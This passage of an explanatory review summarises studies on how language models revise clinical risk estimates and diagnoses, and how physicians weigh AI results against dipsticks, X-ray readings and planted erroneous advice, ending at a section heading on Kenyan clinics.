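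| Average change in error | 3.6 points higher | 3.4 points higher |
| AUROC without and with it | 0.545 and 0.541 | 0.574 and 0.582 |

They also ran seven other open models for ventilation, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families. In all eight models, the previous assessment increased the error more often than it reduced it.

The measure of error makes this look somewhat worse than it is. It compares each estimate with the outcome, counting ventilation as 100% and no ventilation as 0%. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30% and adding the previous assessment raises the model's estimate from 10% to 30%. The new estimate is right, but its expected error rises from 34 to 42 points, because most such patients never need ventilation and 10% is closer to their outcome of 0%. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors, doesn't have this flaw, and it hardly changed (0.281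 without the previous assessment and 0.284 with it, where lower is better).

Half of the snapshots also came from patients who did not need ventilation, so a general upward shift in the estimates would tend to increase the error. Much of the measured harm could come from such a shift. The shift would still be a fault, because an assessment made six hours earlier does not raise a patient's risk.

### When an earlier estimate should count

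Under Bayes' rule, the pretest probability ought to affect the revised estimate. A doctor who takes over a patient should not ignore a colleague's estimate of 90%, because it may rest on a conversation or an examination that the record doesn't mention. An earlier estimate deserves weight to the extent that it reflects evidence missing from the current data.

In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, the previous assessment contained almost no information that was missing from the current data. Each snapshot summarised the previous 24 hours, and the last one came 24 hours after admission, so the current data already covered the patient's whole stay in intensive care. The same model had produced the previous assessment from some of the same measurements, so letting that assessment influence the new estimate risked counting those measurements twice.

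To isolate the effect of the previous estimate, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and replaced that estimate with an invented figure of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, leaving the reasons for it blank. Raising the figure from 10% to 90% raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by an average of 26.2 points for ventilation and 24.5 points for vasopressors. The new estimate would not have changed if the model had ignored the figure, and would have risen by 80 points if the model had treated the figure as a true pretest probability and found the patient's data uninformative. Qwen3-8B gave the figure partial weight, although nothing in the patient's data supported it.

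The model could not detect that the supplied figure was invented, just as it could not detect an error in a real earlier estimate. The average error was 59 points when the figure pointed away from the patient's eventual outcome, compared with 33 when it pointed towards it. An early mistake can therefore persist through later estimates even when the current data count against it. Zeng and Zhang caution against equating this with anchoring in people, because the experiment shows only that the input changes the output.

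### Bad news and good news

In another experiment, the researchers kept the previous assessment fixed and made the patient's new measurements worse or better by equal amounts. These measurements were breathing rate, oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen) and need for extra oxygen.

| Size of change | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow | Estimate if worse | Estimate if better |
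|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 L/min | up 16.4 points | down 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 L/min | up 30.9 points | down 18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 L/min | up 45.2 points | down 25.6 points |

Qwen3-8B almost always revised its estimate in the right direction, and stronger evidence produced larger revisions. Repeating the old measurements left the estimate unchanged in 97% of cases, so longer input alone rarely affected it. However, the model responded more to deterioration than to improvement. Some of the difference could reflect the limits of the scale, since an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each revision by the largest one possible in that direction. The imbalance then disappeared for subtle changes in the patient's condition but remained for moderate and strong ones.

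Equal changes in a measurement are not always equally strong evidence. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 96% can have an alarming drop of seven points but can gain only four. Zeng and Zhang kept their invented values within physiological limits, so some of the "strong" improvements must have been smaller than the deteriorations they were paired with. Part of the imbalance between models' responses to improvement and deterioration may therefore be reasonable. If the rest is a real bias, a model following a recovering patient would lower its risk estimate too slowly, and staff might continue treatment or monitoring for longer than necessary.

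### Keeping only the revisions that measurements support

Cautionary instructions did not make Qwen3-8B's estimates more accurate. One instruction, to assess the current data before considering the previous assessment, slightly reduced the pull towards the old estimate, by 1.4 points, without a significant change in error. Another warned that the previous assessment might be wrong or out of date. This reduced the pull by 1.3 points but increased the average error by 0.4 points.

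As an alternative, Zeng and Zhang propose a rule outside the model, the Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update. For each snapshot, the model makes two estimates, one with the previous assessment and one without. The rule then scores each of seven respiratory measurements +1 if it has clearly worsened since the last snapshot, −1 if it has clearly improved and 0 otherwise. It uses the estimate made with the previous assessment only if the total is in the same direction as the change that assessment caused and reaches a set size. Otherwise, it uses the estimate made from current data alone.

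Suppose the estimate is 40% from current data alone and 55% with the previous assessment included. If the patient's oxygen saturation has fallen by three points and the oxygen flow has risen by 2 L/min, each change adds one vote, for a total of +2. Under a rule that requires two votes, the estimate becomes 55%. If only the saturation has fallen, the total is +1 and the estimate stays at 40%.

When the rule required two votes, it kept the influence of the previous assessment in only 5.6% of later snapshots. Among the kept revisions that changed the error, 46.9% increased it, compared with 60.4% without the rule. Keeping the same number of revisions at random also gave 60.4% on average, so voting selected better revisions than chance did. Requiring three votes lowered the share that increased the error to 41.6% but kept only 1.7% of estimates, and the improvement over two votes could have been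 due to chance.

The average error with the two-vote rule was no lower than with the current data alone. A hospital using this model could do as well by leaving the old estimate out of the input. The rule would be more useful if the earlier assessment drew on information missing from the later data, such as a doctor's notes. Zeng and Zhang did not test this, as they used mainly structured measurements.

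It is unclear how far these results apply to better models. An AUROC of about 0.54 is close to chance, and Qwen3-8B's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% for every patient. Matching made the task harder by removing age and sex as clues. Still, an earlier estimate from such a weak predictor is mostly noise, and one from a good predictor might do less damage. The eight models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the values set during training), and size did not reliably help within that range. The imbalance between harmful and helpful revisions was smaller in the larger Qwen and Mistral models but greater in the larger MedGemma model. The researchers ran the instruction, evidence and voting experiments only on Qwen3-8B.

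### Committing to a diagnosis too early

A model can also have a sensible estimate but act on it at the wrong time. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) converted 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. After every finding, the model had to choose one of ten diagnoses or wait for more evidence. Three commercial language models marked the point where the findings first ruled out the nine wrong answers, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

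All nine open-weight models tested often answered at the wrong time. Qwen3-8B answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99.1% of cases and was right in 10.9% of the cases it answered, about the rate expected from guessing. Larger and newer models answered early less often, but many then kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient or never answered at all. In the runs that reached the point of sufficient evidence, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70–86%, so lack of knowledge does not explain these timing errors. Blocking early answers until the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy in the affected cases by 30 to 48 percentage points.

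Longer reasoning made the problem worse. With reasoning mode on, seven models answered early in 94% to 99.7% of cases. The accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the best, fell from 72.9% to 36.8%.

Changing the order of the early findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons, although under Bayes' rule the order should not matter. The models' probabilities were nearly the same in both orders once the evidence was sufficient, so the order mainly affected when the models committed to a diagnosis and which one they chose. In 318 cases, the researchers also inserted a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. A strongly misleading finding lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than a weakly misleading one, and its effect persisted after all the real evidence had arrived.

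Their remedy, like Zeng and Zhang's, requires the model's proposal to pass a check before it takes effect. The system retrieves notes on which findings distinguish similar diseases, and the model proposes a diagnosis. A separate call to the same model then judges whether the evidence is sufficient and must quote the findings it relies on. Software confirms that the quotations appear in the patient's record. Accuracy rose in all five models tested, by 12 to 51 percentage points. The largest gain was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from 34.2% to 85.3%, mostly because it had left 59.8% of cases unanswered without the system. When it answered, it had already been right about 85% of the time.

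A doctor often should act before ruling out all but one diagnosis. If the probability of sepsis has passed the treatment threshold, waiting for certainty may harm the patient. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify when a diagnosis is established, which is different from identifying when to treat. Published case reports also overrepresent unusual diseases.

### Asking for the right evidence

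Feng and colleagues supplied the findings in a fixed order, but a doctor has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to run. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, studied these decisions in 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the full record. Starting from the patient's initial presentation, the model requested one piece of information at a time. For comparison, it also selected the facts it rated most useful from the completed case, with the diagnosis withheld.

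The model reached the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases after three requests for facts, and in 73.5% when given three facts chosen in hindsight. After twelve requests, the figures were 52.5% and 77.3%. A quarter of the requests repeated a known fact, and another 16% matched nothing in the record. These wasted requests explain only part of the gap, because accuracy with facts chosen in hindsight was still 63.0% when Ling limited them to the number the model had actually obtained. Giving the model a menu of possible questions did not improve accuracy. In 65% of cases, the model's first six requests did not obtain the fact it would later rank as most useful. Adding that fact to a failed case corrected the diagnosis far more often than adding another fact from the same record.

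Hindsight shows which tests were informative, and a physician would also choose better questions after seeing the answers. Ling accepts that some of the gap is unavoidable. The model in this experiment is given as GPT-5.5 in the main text but as DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendix. The gap appeared in all four models Ling compared on a smaller set of 59 cases, although for one it could have been due to chance.

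Ling also found that a large change in a model's probabilities could move it towards or away from the right diagnosis. This qualifies a finding in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) that models whose confidence shifted more as information arrived tended to improve more in accuracy. Better models may revise their estimates more, but the size of a particular revision doesn't show whether it was correct.

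### Tests of frontier models

None of these studies repeats Zeng and Zhang's comparison, with and without the earlier estimate, in a leading commercial model. In the closest test, *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar gave 22 models short cases with four possible diagnoses, once without a single misleading detail and once with it. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and muscle pain for five days, and the intended answer is a respiratory infection. The misleading detail is that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which suggests malaria.

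On the 21 cases that 47 clinicians and medical students also answered, these participants chose the suggested diagnosis 2.0% of the time without the detail and 27.8% of the time with it. Three frontier models tested in June 2026 (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) chose it 0.1% of the time without the detail and 59.4% of the time with it. The models were therefore more accurate than the participants without the detail but less accurate with it. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes another study in which models' biases were often larger than doctors'.

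It is debatable whether all of these answers were errors. The participants confirmed the intended diagnosis in 86.3% of responses to the cases without the detail, but in only 54.6% with it. The claim that the detail should not change the answer therefore depends mainly on the judgement of the study's own physicians. A recent trip to Nigeria is evidence for malaria, and a doctor should probably test for it even if a respiratory infection is more likely. If one model raises the probability of malaria from 1% to 20% and another raises it from 1% to 60%, a forced choice can distinguish them only if they then rank different diagnoses first.

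An instruction to prioritise common causes and treat vivid details with caution roughly halved the effect. Across all 100 cases in the study, when the detail was present, the frontier models chose the suggested diagnosis 50.7% of the time under a neutral instruction and 25.6% under this one. Zeng and Zhang's warnings about the earlier estimate helped much less, perhaps because they did not identify which evidence deserved less weight. But Nadkarni and Omar had revised or removed any case in which the detail made the suggested diagnosis the most likely one, so their results can't show how often the same instruction would lead a model to dismiss malaria in a traveller who has it. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to the way many clinicians use these models.

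Misleading information can also come from the patient. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models were almost as accurate in an ordinary simulated conversation as when they received the whole case at once. Their accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient's account reflected a cognitive bias.

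## How physicians weigh an AI estimate against other evidence

How much an AI estimate should change a physician's own estimate depends on how accurate the AI is and how much of its evidence the physician has already taken into account. Huang and colleagues tested how physicians handle both factors in the Danish survey experiment that supplied the accuracy figures for the woman's dipstick.

### The same result from a dipstick or an AI tool

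In late 2025, the researchers sent 1,607 invitations to Danish primary care clinics. They analysed the answers of 372 physicians from 346 clinics, which were 21.5% of the clinics in the country. Each physician read six short descriptions of women aged 22 to 35, whose symptoms ranged from occasional burning during urination to severe burning with abdominal discomfort. Three of the women had type 1 diabetes, which raises the risk of complications and so makes antibiotics more worthwhile. The physician estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe. The survey then showed a positive or negative result, chosen at random, and the physician answered both questions again.

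The result came from a leukocyte dipstick for 193 physicians and from the hypothetical AI tool for the other 179. The tool predicts the result of a urine culture from the patient's record and the current dipstick result, and the researchers asked physicians to assume that it had clinical approval. Both groups received the same accuracy figures, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so under Bayes' rule they should have responded the same way.

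The dipstick changed physicians' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The AI tool changed them by 7.6 points less, or 41%. Much of this gap came from physicians who barely responded to the tool. Huang and colleagues counted physicians as non-adopters if their estimates moved by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. By this definition, 34.1% of the AI group were non-adopters, compared with 6.7% of the dipstick group.

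The sample in *AI adoption in primary care* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2025) was smaller than planned. The researchers preregistered a target of 500 physicians, which they expected to be enough to detect a difference of 2.5 points. The observed gap is three times as large, so the shortfall hardly weakens this result. It matters more for the smaller differences in prescribing.

### Too little weight on a negative result

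A change in percentage points doesn't show whether a physician revised an estimate by the right amount. To measure that, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. They then estimated how much weight physicians gave to each part:

log(post-test odds) = a × log(pretest odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives both parts a weight of 1. If b, the weight on the result, is 0, the physician ignores the result. If b is 0.5, the physician responds to the square root of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of 2. The researchers estimated b separately for positive and negative results.

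| Weight on | Dipstick, all physicians | AI tool, all physicians | Dipstick, adopters only | AI tool, adopters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest odds | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Positive result | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| Negative result | 1.12 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.77 |

Physicians weighed the dipstick result almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, which corresponds to a weight of 1. They gave a positive AI result a weight of 0.87, also statistically indistinguishable from 1, but they gave a negative one a weight of 0.55, which was far too low. Adopters showed the same imbalance, though their weights are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers selected adopters for having changed their estimates.

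For the woman with urinary symptoms, whose pretest probability is 20%, a negative result should lower the estimate to 8%. With a weight of 0.55, the likelihood ratio of 1/3 acts like a ratio of about 0.55, and her estimate falls only to 12%. After a positive result, a weight of 0.87 turns the ratio of 2 into 1.8, and her estimate rises to 31% instead of 33%. (Both figures leave the pretest odds at full weight, for simplicity.)

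A ratio of 1.8 raises the odds by the same factor as a ratio of 0.55 lowers them. Physicians therefore treated positive and negative AI results as equally strong evidence, although the accuracy figures they were shown made the negative result stronger. They did not make this mistake with the dipstick. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Medical students learn the mnemonic "SnNout", meaning that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules a disease out, and Danish doctors learn that leukocytes are good for ruling out a urinary infection. Nobody had taught them a similar rule for the AI tool, and few seem to have worked it out from the figures.

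This error can lead to unnecessary prescriptions. Suppose a second woman has severe burning, and her doctor puts the probability of infection at 60%, above the invented treatment threshold of 40%. A negative result should lower the estimate to 33%, so the doctor should no longer prescribe. If the doctor gives the result a weight of only 0.55, the estimate falls to 45% and the woman still gets antibiotics.

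In 210 cases in the experiment, the physician had wanted to prescribe before seeing a negative result. Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their minds in 40% of these cases, and those who saw the AI tool's result did so 15 percentage points less often (p = 0.037). After a positive result, whether it came from the dipstick or the AI tool made no difference to how often physicians started prescribing. Across all cases with a negative result, physicians in the dipstick group prescribed 14% of the time and those in the AI group about four percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The evidence on prescribing is therefore weaker than the evidence on beliefs. The researchers also did not judge which prescriptions were right, because the patients were invented and had no true infection status.

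### Counting the dipstick twice

The AI tool in the experiment already used the dipstick result. This caused no difficulty in the first six cases, because physicians saw either the AI estimate or the dipstick result, but not both. In practice, a doctor who uses such a tool will usually also know the dipstick result.

Suppose the woman's AI result is positive and already takes her positive dipstick into account, so the correct estimate is 33%, or odds of 0.5. Her doctor then looks at the dipstick and treats it as further evidence. If the dipstick has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, as it did for half of the physicians in this part of the experiment, its likelihood ratio is 0.70 / (1 − 0.50) = 1.4. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 raises them to 0.7, or an estimate of 41%. This is above the 40% threshold, so the woman gets antibiotics because her doctor counted the dipstick twice.

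To test whether physicians do this, Huang and colleagues added three cases with mild symptoms in which everyone saw both the AI result and the dipstick result, which always agreed. They told 177 physicians, with a reminder on every screen, that the AI tool included the dipstick. They told the other 195 that it did not. Two independent results are stronger evidence than two overlapping ones, so by Bayes' rule the first group should have changed their estimates by 7.3 percentage points less. The actual difference was 0.2 points, and the data rule out a difference much larger than three points.

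Equal responses could mean that one group overreacted, that the other underreacted, or both. Readers can use the published weights to calculate the combined likelihood ratio that physicians applied when both results were positive.

| Two positive results | AI tool includes the dipstick | AI tool does not include it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct likelihood ratio (average) | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Likelihood ratio physicians applied | 3.1 | 3.0 |

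Physicians gave too much weight to overlapping evidence and too little to independent evidence. They seem to have applied the same rough rule to any two results that agreed, without using what the survey told them about the overlap.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The pattern was the same after they excluded physicians who had ignored the AI tool earlier. Fewer than 30% of physicians believed they could interpret a dipstick better than the tool could, which would justify giving the dipstick extra weight, and excluding them didn't change the pattern either. A dipstick may also add a little information even when the tool has used it, because the tool's "positive" doesn't show how far the patient's risk is above the cut-off. That could justify a small response to the dipstick, but not an equal response in both groups.

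Double counting also appeared to affect treatment. For 80 physicians, the researchers could compare an early case that showed only the AI result with later cases that also showed the redundant dipstick. The symptoms and the accuracy of the AI result were the same in both. When the results were positive, prescribing rose from about 8% in the early case to 16% in the later ones. The physicians had already seen these symptoms by then, so something other than the dipstick may have contributed. There was no comparable effect when the results were negative, but almost nobody had prescribed in those cases to begin with.

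The two results always agreed, so the experiment can't show what physicians do when the results conflict. If the woman's AI result were positive and her dipstick negative, double counting would lower her estimate instead of raising it. A negative result on the weaker dipstick has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, so her doctor would lower the estimate from 33% to 23%, even though the AI estimate already included the dipstick result.

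### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Radiologists make both errors too, in quite different circumstances. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. The AI, CheXpert, was a 2019 model trained on more than 224,000 X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding instead of a positive or negative result. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model did not have.

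Most of the radiologists read each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones. A further 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The readings from these last two groups show how the AI changed an individual radiologist's estimate for a given patient.

There is often no definitive test for what an X-ray shows, so the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have reached an AUROC of 0.88.

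Seeing the AI's probabilities narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' judgement. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer to that judgement. Some of that benefit may come from how the researchers measured accuracy, because the specialists had read the same history.

On average, the gains and losses from AI assistance cancelled out. Radiologists did better with it when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. Under-weighting alone can't explain the losses, because a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts in the right direction, though not far enough, and does better than without it.

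Double counting, by contrast, can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding and the AI estimates one patient's probability at 30%. Compared with the average patient, this is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow on the same X-ray and put the probability at 50%. Among patients with such a shadow, the AI usually gives a much higher estimate when the finding is present. If it gives an estimate of about 30% for one in five of those with the finding and two in five of those without it, the correct likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the radiologist should lower the probability to 33%. A radiologist who treats the AI estimate as independent evidence will raise the probability instead.

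The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although a correct combination would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how radiologists might combine the two sources. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI as independent of their own reading and gave their own estimate a weight of 0.88 and the AI only 0.26. In the example, a weight of 0.26 on the AI would raise the estimate from 50% to 59%.

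A low weight on the AI is partly justified here, because overlapping evidence adds less than it seems to. But the weight was still well below 1, at 0.25 and 0.53, in two models that accounted for the overlap, though these models fitted the data less well. These figures depend on how well the researchers captured what each radiologist had seen in the X-ray, which they inferred from the estimates made without the AI. The main finding, that a relatively accurate AI did not help on average, does not depend on such modelling.

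### Why physicians give the AI less weight

Unfamiliarity is an obvious explanation, since the Danish physicians had used dipsticks for years but first saw the AI tool in a survey that took about 20 minutes. Those who ignored it tended to work in clinics that relied more on telephone consultations and used the microscope less. They were no older than the others and no less familiar with generative AI.

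Experience seems to change how often physicians reject an AI result. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as it introduced a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned when the tool was right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which. The tool's interface also improved during the study.

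Familiarity doesn't remove the problem entirely. About 60% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had already used AI tools, and the researchers showed every participant 50 example patients with the model's output before the experiment began. In the study of lung clots, some radiologists still rejected half of the positive results after years of using the AI.

Physicians themselves gave opacity as the reason for ignoring the tool's result. After the first six cases, Huang and colleagues asked physicians in the AI group what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Those who said they distrusted the tool, or couldn't see how it reached its result, were more likely to have ignored it. Those who mentioned its accuracy, or the additional data it used, were more likely to have followed it. But they answered after making their decisions, so some may have been justifying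 a choice they had made for other reasons. Opacity also doesn't explain why physicians gave negative results so little weight, since the tool was equally opaque when its result was positive.

A physician who reads that a new tool has a sensitivity of 80% may reasonably suspect that it will do worse in practice, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did. The weights of 0.87 and 0.55 are what one would expect if physicians believed that the tool's sensitivity and specificity were each about 65%, which would mean that it missed about 35% of infections instead of 20%.

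Huang and colleagues argue against this explanation. Before the survey gave any figures, physicians estimated the dipstick's average sensitivity at 76% and specificity at 50%, so the AI tool should have looked slightly better than the dipstick. Even among the 94 physicians whose estimates were below the stated figures on both measures, the AI tool changed beliefs by 5.5 points less than the dipstick did. However, the estimates show only what physicians thought of the dipstick. Physicians may still have trusted the figures for a real test more than those for a hypothetical one.

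The implied specificity is a stronger argument against distrust as the explanation. It was 65%, and about 70% among adopters, although the survey had told physicians it was 60%. Physicians who doubted the tool would have no reason to believe that it gave fewer false alarms than stated. The result fits better with the researchers' view that physicians failed to notice that positive and negative results differed in strength. Distrust may explain why a third of them ignored the tool, but the rest may have misread it because they lacked a rule of thumb.

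Fear of being sued is an unlikely cause in Denmark. None of the physicians mentioned liability, malpractice litigation is almost unknown there, and the compensation system for injured patients doesn't blame individual doctors. In countries where patients sue more often, doctors may be more reluctant to rule out a disease based on an AI tool's estimate, or more afraid to override one. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which a radiologist always reports the higher of the two estimates. It fitted the data worse than their preferred model, and it can't explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

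Having information the AI lacks can be an excellent reason for a physician to give its estimate less weight. The benefit of clinical history in the X-ray experiment suggests that such information is valuable. But it can't explain the Danish result, because the physicians there had only the case descriptions.

A related and stronger objection is that the Danish tool used the patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which also appeared in the case descriptions. A careful physician who had already considered a woman's diabetes might therefore give the AI result less weight than an equally accurate dipstick, which measures something new. But the descriptions contained little medical history, so the overlap was probably small. It would also be odd if physicians had allowed for this subtle overlap in the first six cases and then ignored a much plainer one in the last three, where it was noted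 on every screen of the survey.

The Danish experiment shows how physicians first respond to an unfamiliar tool, but not how they would treat a real one after months of use. Their answers are somewhat related to practice, since the physicians who prescribed most in the survey worked in clinics that prescribed more antibiotics to similar patients. However, a wrong answer harmed nobody, and physicians couldn't ask patients more questions or learn afterwards whether the AI had been right.

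### Whether to show physicians what the AI used

More than three quarters of the Danish physicians considered it important to see the dipstick result separately, even when the AI result already included it. Seeing the inputs is useful because a doctor otherwise won't notice that the tool used last month's dipstick result, or one that a colleague misread. But the doctor may then count the same result twice, and a reminder on every screen did not prevent this.

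Huang and colleagues discuss two ways to prevent this double counting. One is to let the tool combine all the evidence and show only the final estimate. The doctor then can't count the dipstick twice, but also has no way to check the tool. This would be hard to arrange in a clinic where the doctor or a nurse performs and reads the dipstick test.

The other approach is to build a tool that leaves out whatever the doctor already knows. If the woman's AI result came only from her medical history and were independent of the dipstick, her doctor could correctly multiply the two ratios, and 41% would be the right estimate. But this design leaves the doctor to combine the evidence, and the Danish physicians gave independent results too little weight. The tool would also lose accuracy if the dipstick means something different in patients with certain histories, because it could no longer account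 for that.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated which X-rays a hospital should leave to the AI, which to a radiologist alone and which to a radiologist who sees the AI's probabilities, given the accuracy of each option and the cost of a radiologist's time. Because radiologists combined the AI's probabilities with their own evidence so poorly, the best arrangement sent most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its output. If they had combined the two correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists working with the AI.

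## When physicians accept wrong AI advice

The Danish physicians gave an AI tool's results too little weight, especially negative ones. Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and follow wrong AI advice. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. In ordinary practice nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, so researchers often plant errors and measure how much worse physicians do.

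### Planted errors in GPT-4o's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

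Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. The other half received six recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
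|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

Participants did not have to read the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did. Three of the six recommendations had no planted errors in either group, so the gap between the groups' reasoning scores probably comes from the other three. If so, the errors lowered the reasoning score in those three cases by about 28 points.

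That figure doesn't measure the harm done by wrong advice, because no group worked without AI. In the three altered cases, one group had wrong advice and the other had correct advice. Suppose physicians scored 57% with the wrong advice and 85% with the correct advice. If they would have scored 70% on their own, the wrong advice lowered their score by 13 points, and correct advice would have raised it by 15. If they would have scored 57% on their own, the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole gap is the benefit of correct advice. The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled physicians, but the published results cover 44.

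An older trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), did include a baseline without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to identify the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on, which might have exposed the bias. With the heat maps, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and this small improvement over the biased model without them could have been due to chance.

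In that trial, bad advice hurt much more than good advice helped. If the same was true in Pakistan, harm from bad advice accounted for most of the gap there. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also cites research showing that access to an AI system does not necessarily improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. But GPT-4o's correct recommendations may have been more useful than the older model's predictions, so it remains unknown how much of the gap was harm.

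### A wrong label that experience could have corrected

A physician who follows wrong advice once may still learn from what happens to the patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, PLOS Digital Health, July 2026) tested this in two online experiments. Physicians decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with "Lyndsay syndrome", an invented disease, and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The classification was worthless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

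After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians): high / low sensitivity | Experiment 2 (118 physicians): high / low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
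| Patients given the drug | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 |

The physicians' decisions helped make the label look right. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others. The difference arises only because physicians treated fewer of the others. To discover this, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone, which were the same in both groups.

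The first experiment is a rather harsh test because a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers this small, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 20 points, so a physician who trusted the label at the start could reasonably still have trusted it somewhat at the end.

That defence does not apply to the ratings in the second experiment. A typical physician there treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, enough to show that the drug's effect was far below 47 or 68 points. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate on the drug, in both experiments. Perhaps many physicians reported how often treated patients recovered and forgot to subtract those who would have recovered anyway.

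The AI labels do not account for all of this overestimation, because people also overrate useless treatments without any AI label, particularly when most patients recover on their own. The effect of the labels is the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels not explicitly attributed to AI. Physicians may therefore defer to an official-looking category whatever its source. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who viewed AI more favourably in general, did not follow the labels significantly more.

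The setting was also very artificial. Physicians had no medical history to work from, no knowledge of the disease and no information about whether anyone had tested the AI. Many probably assumed it had been tested.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

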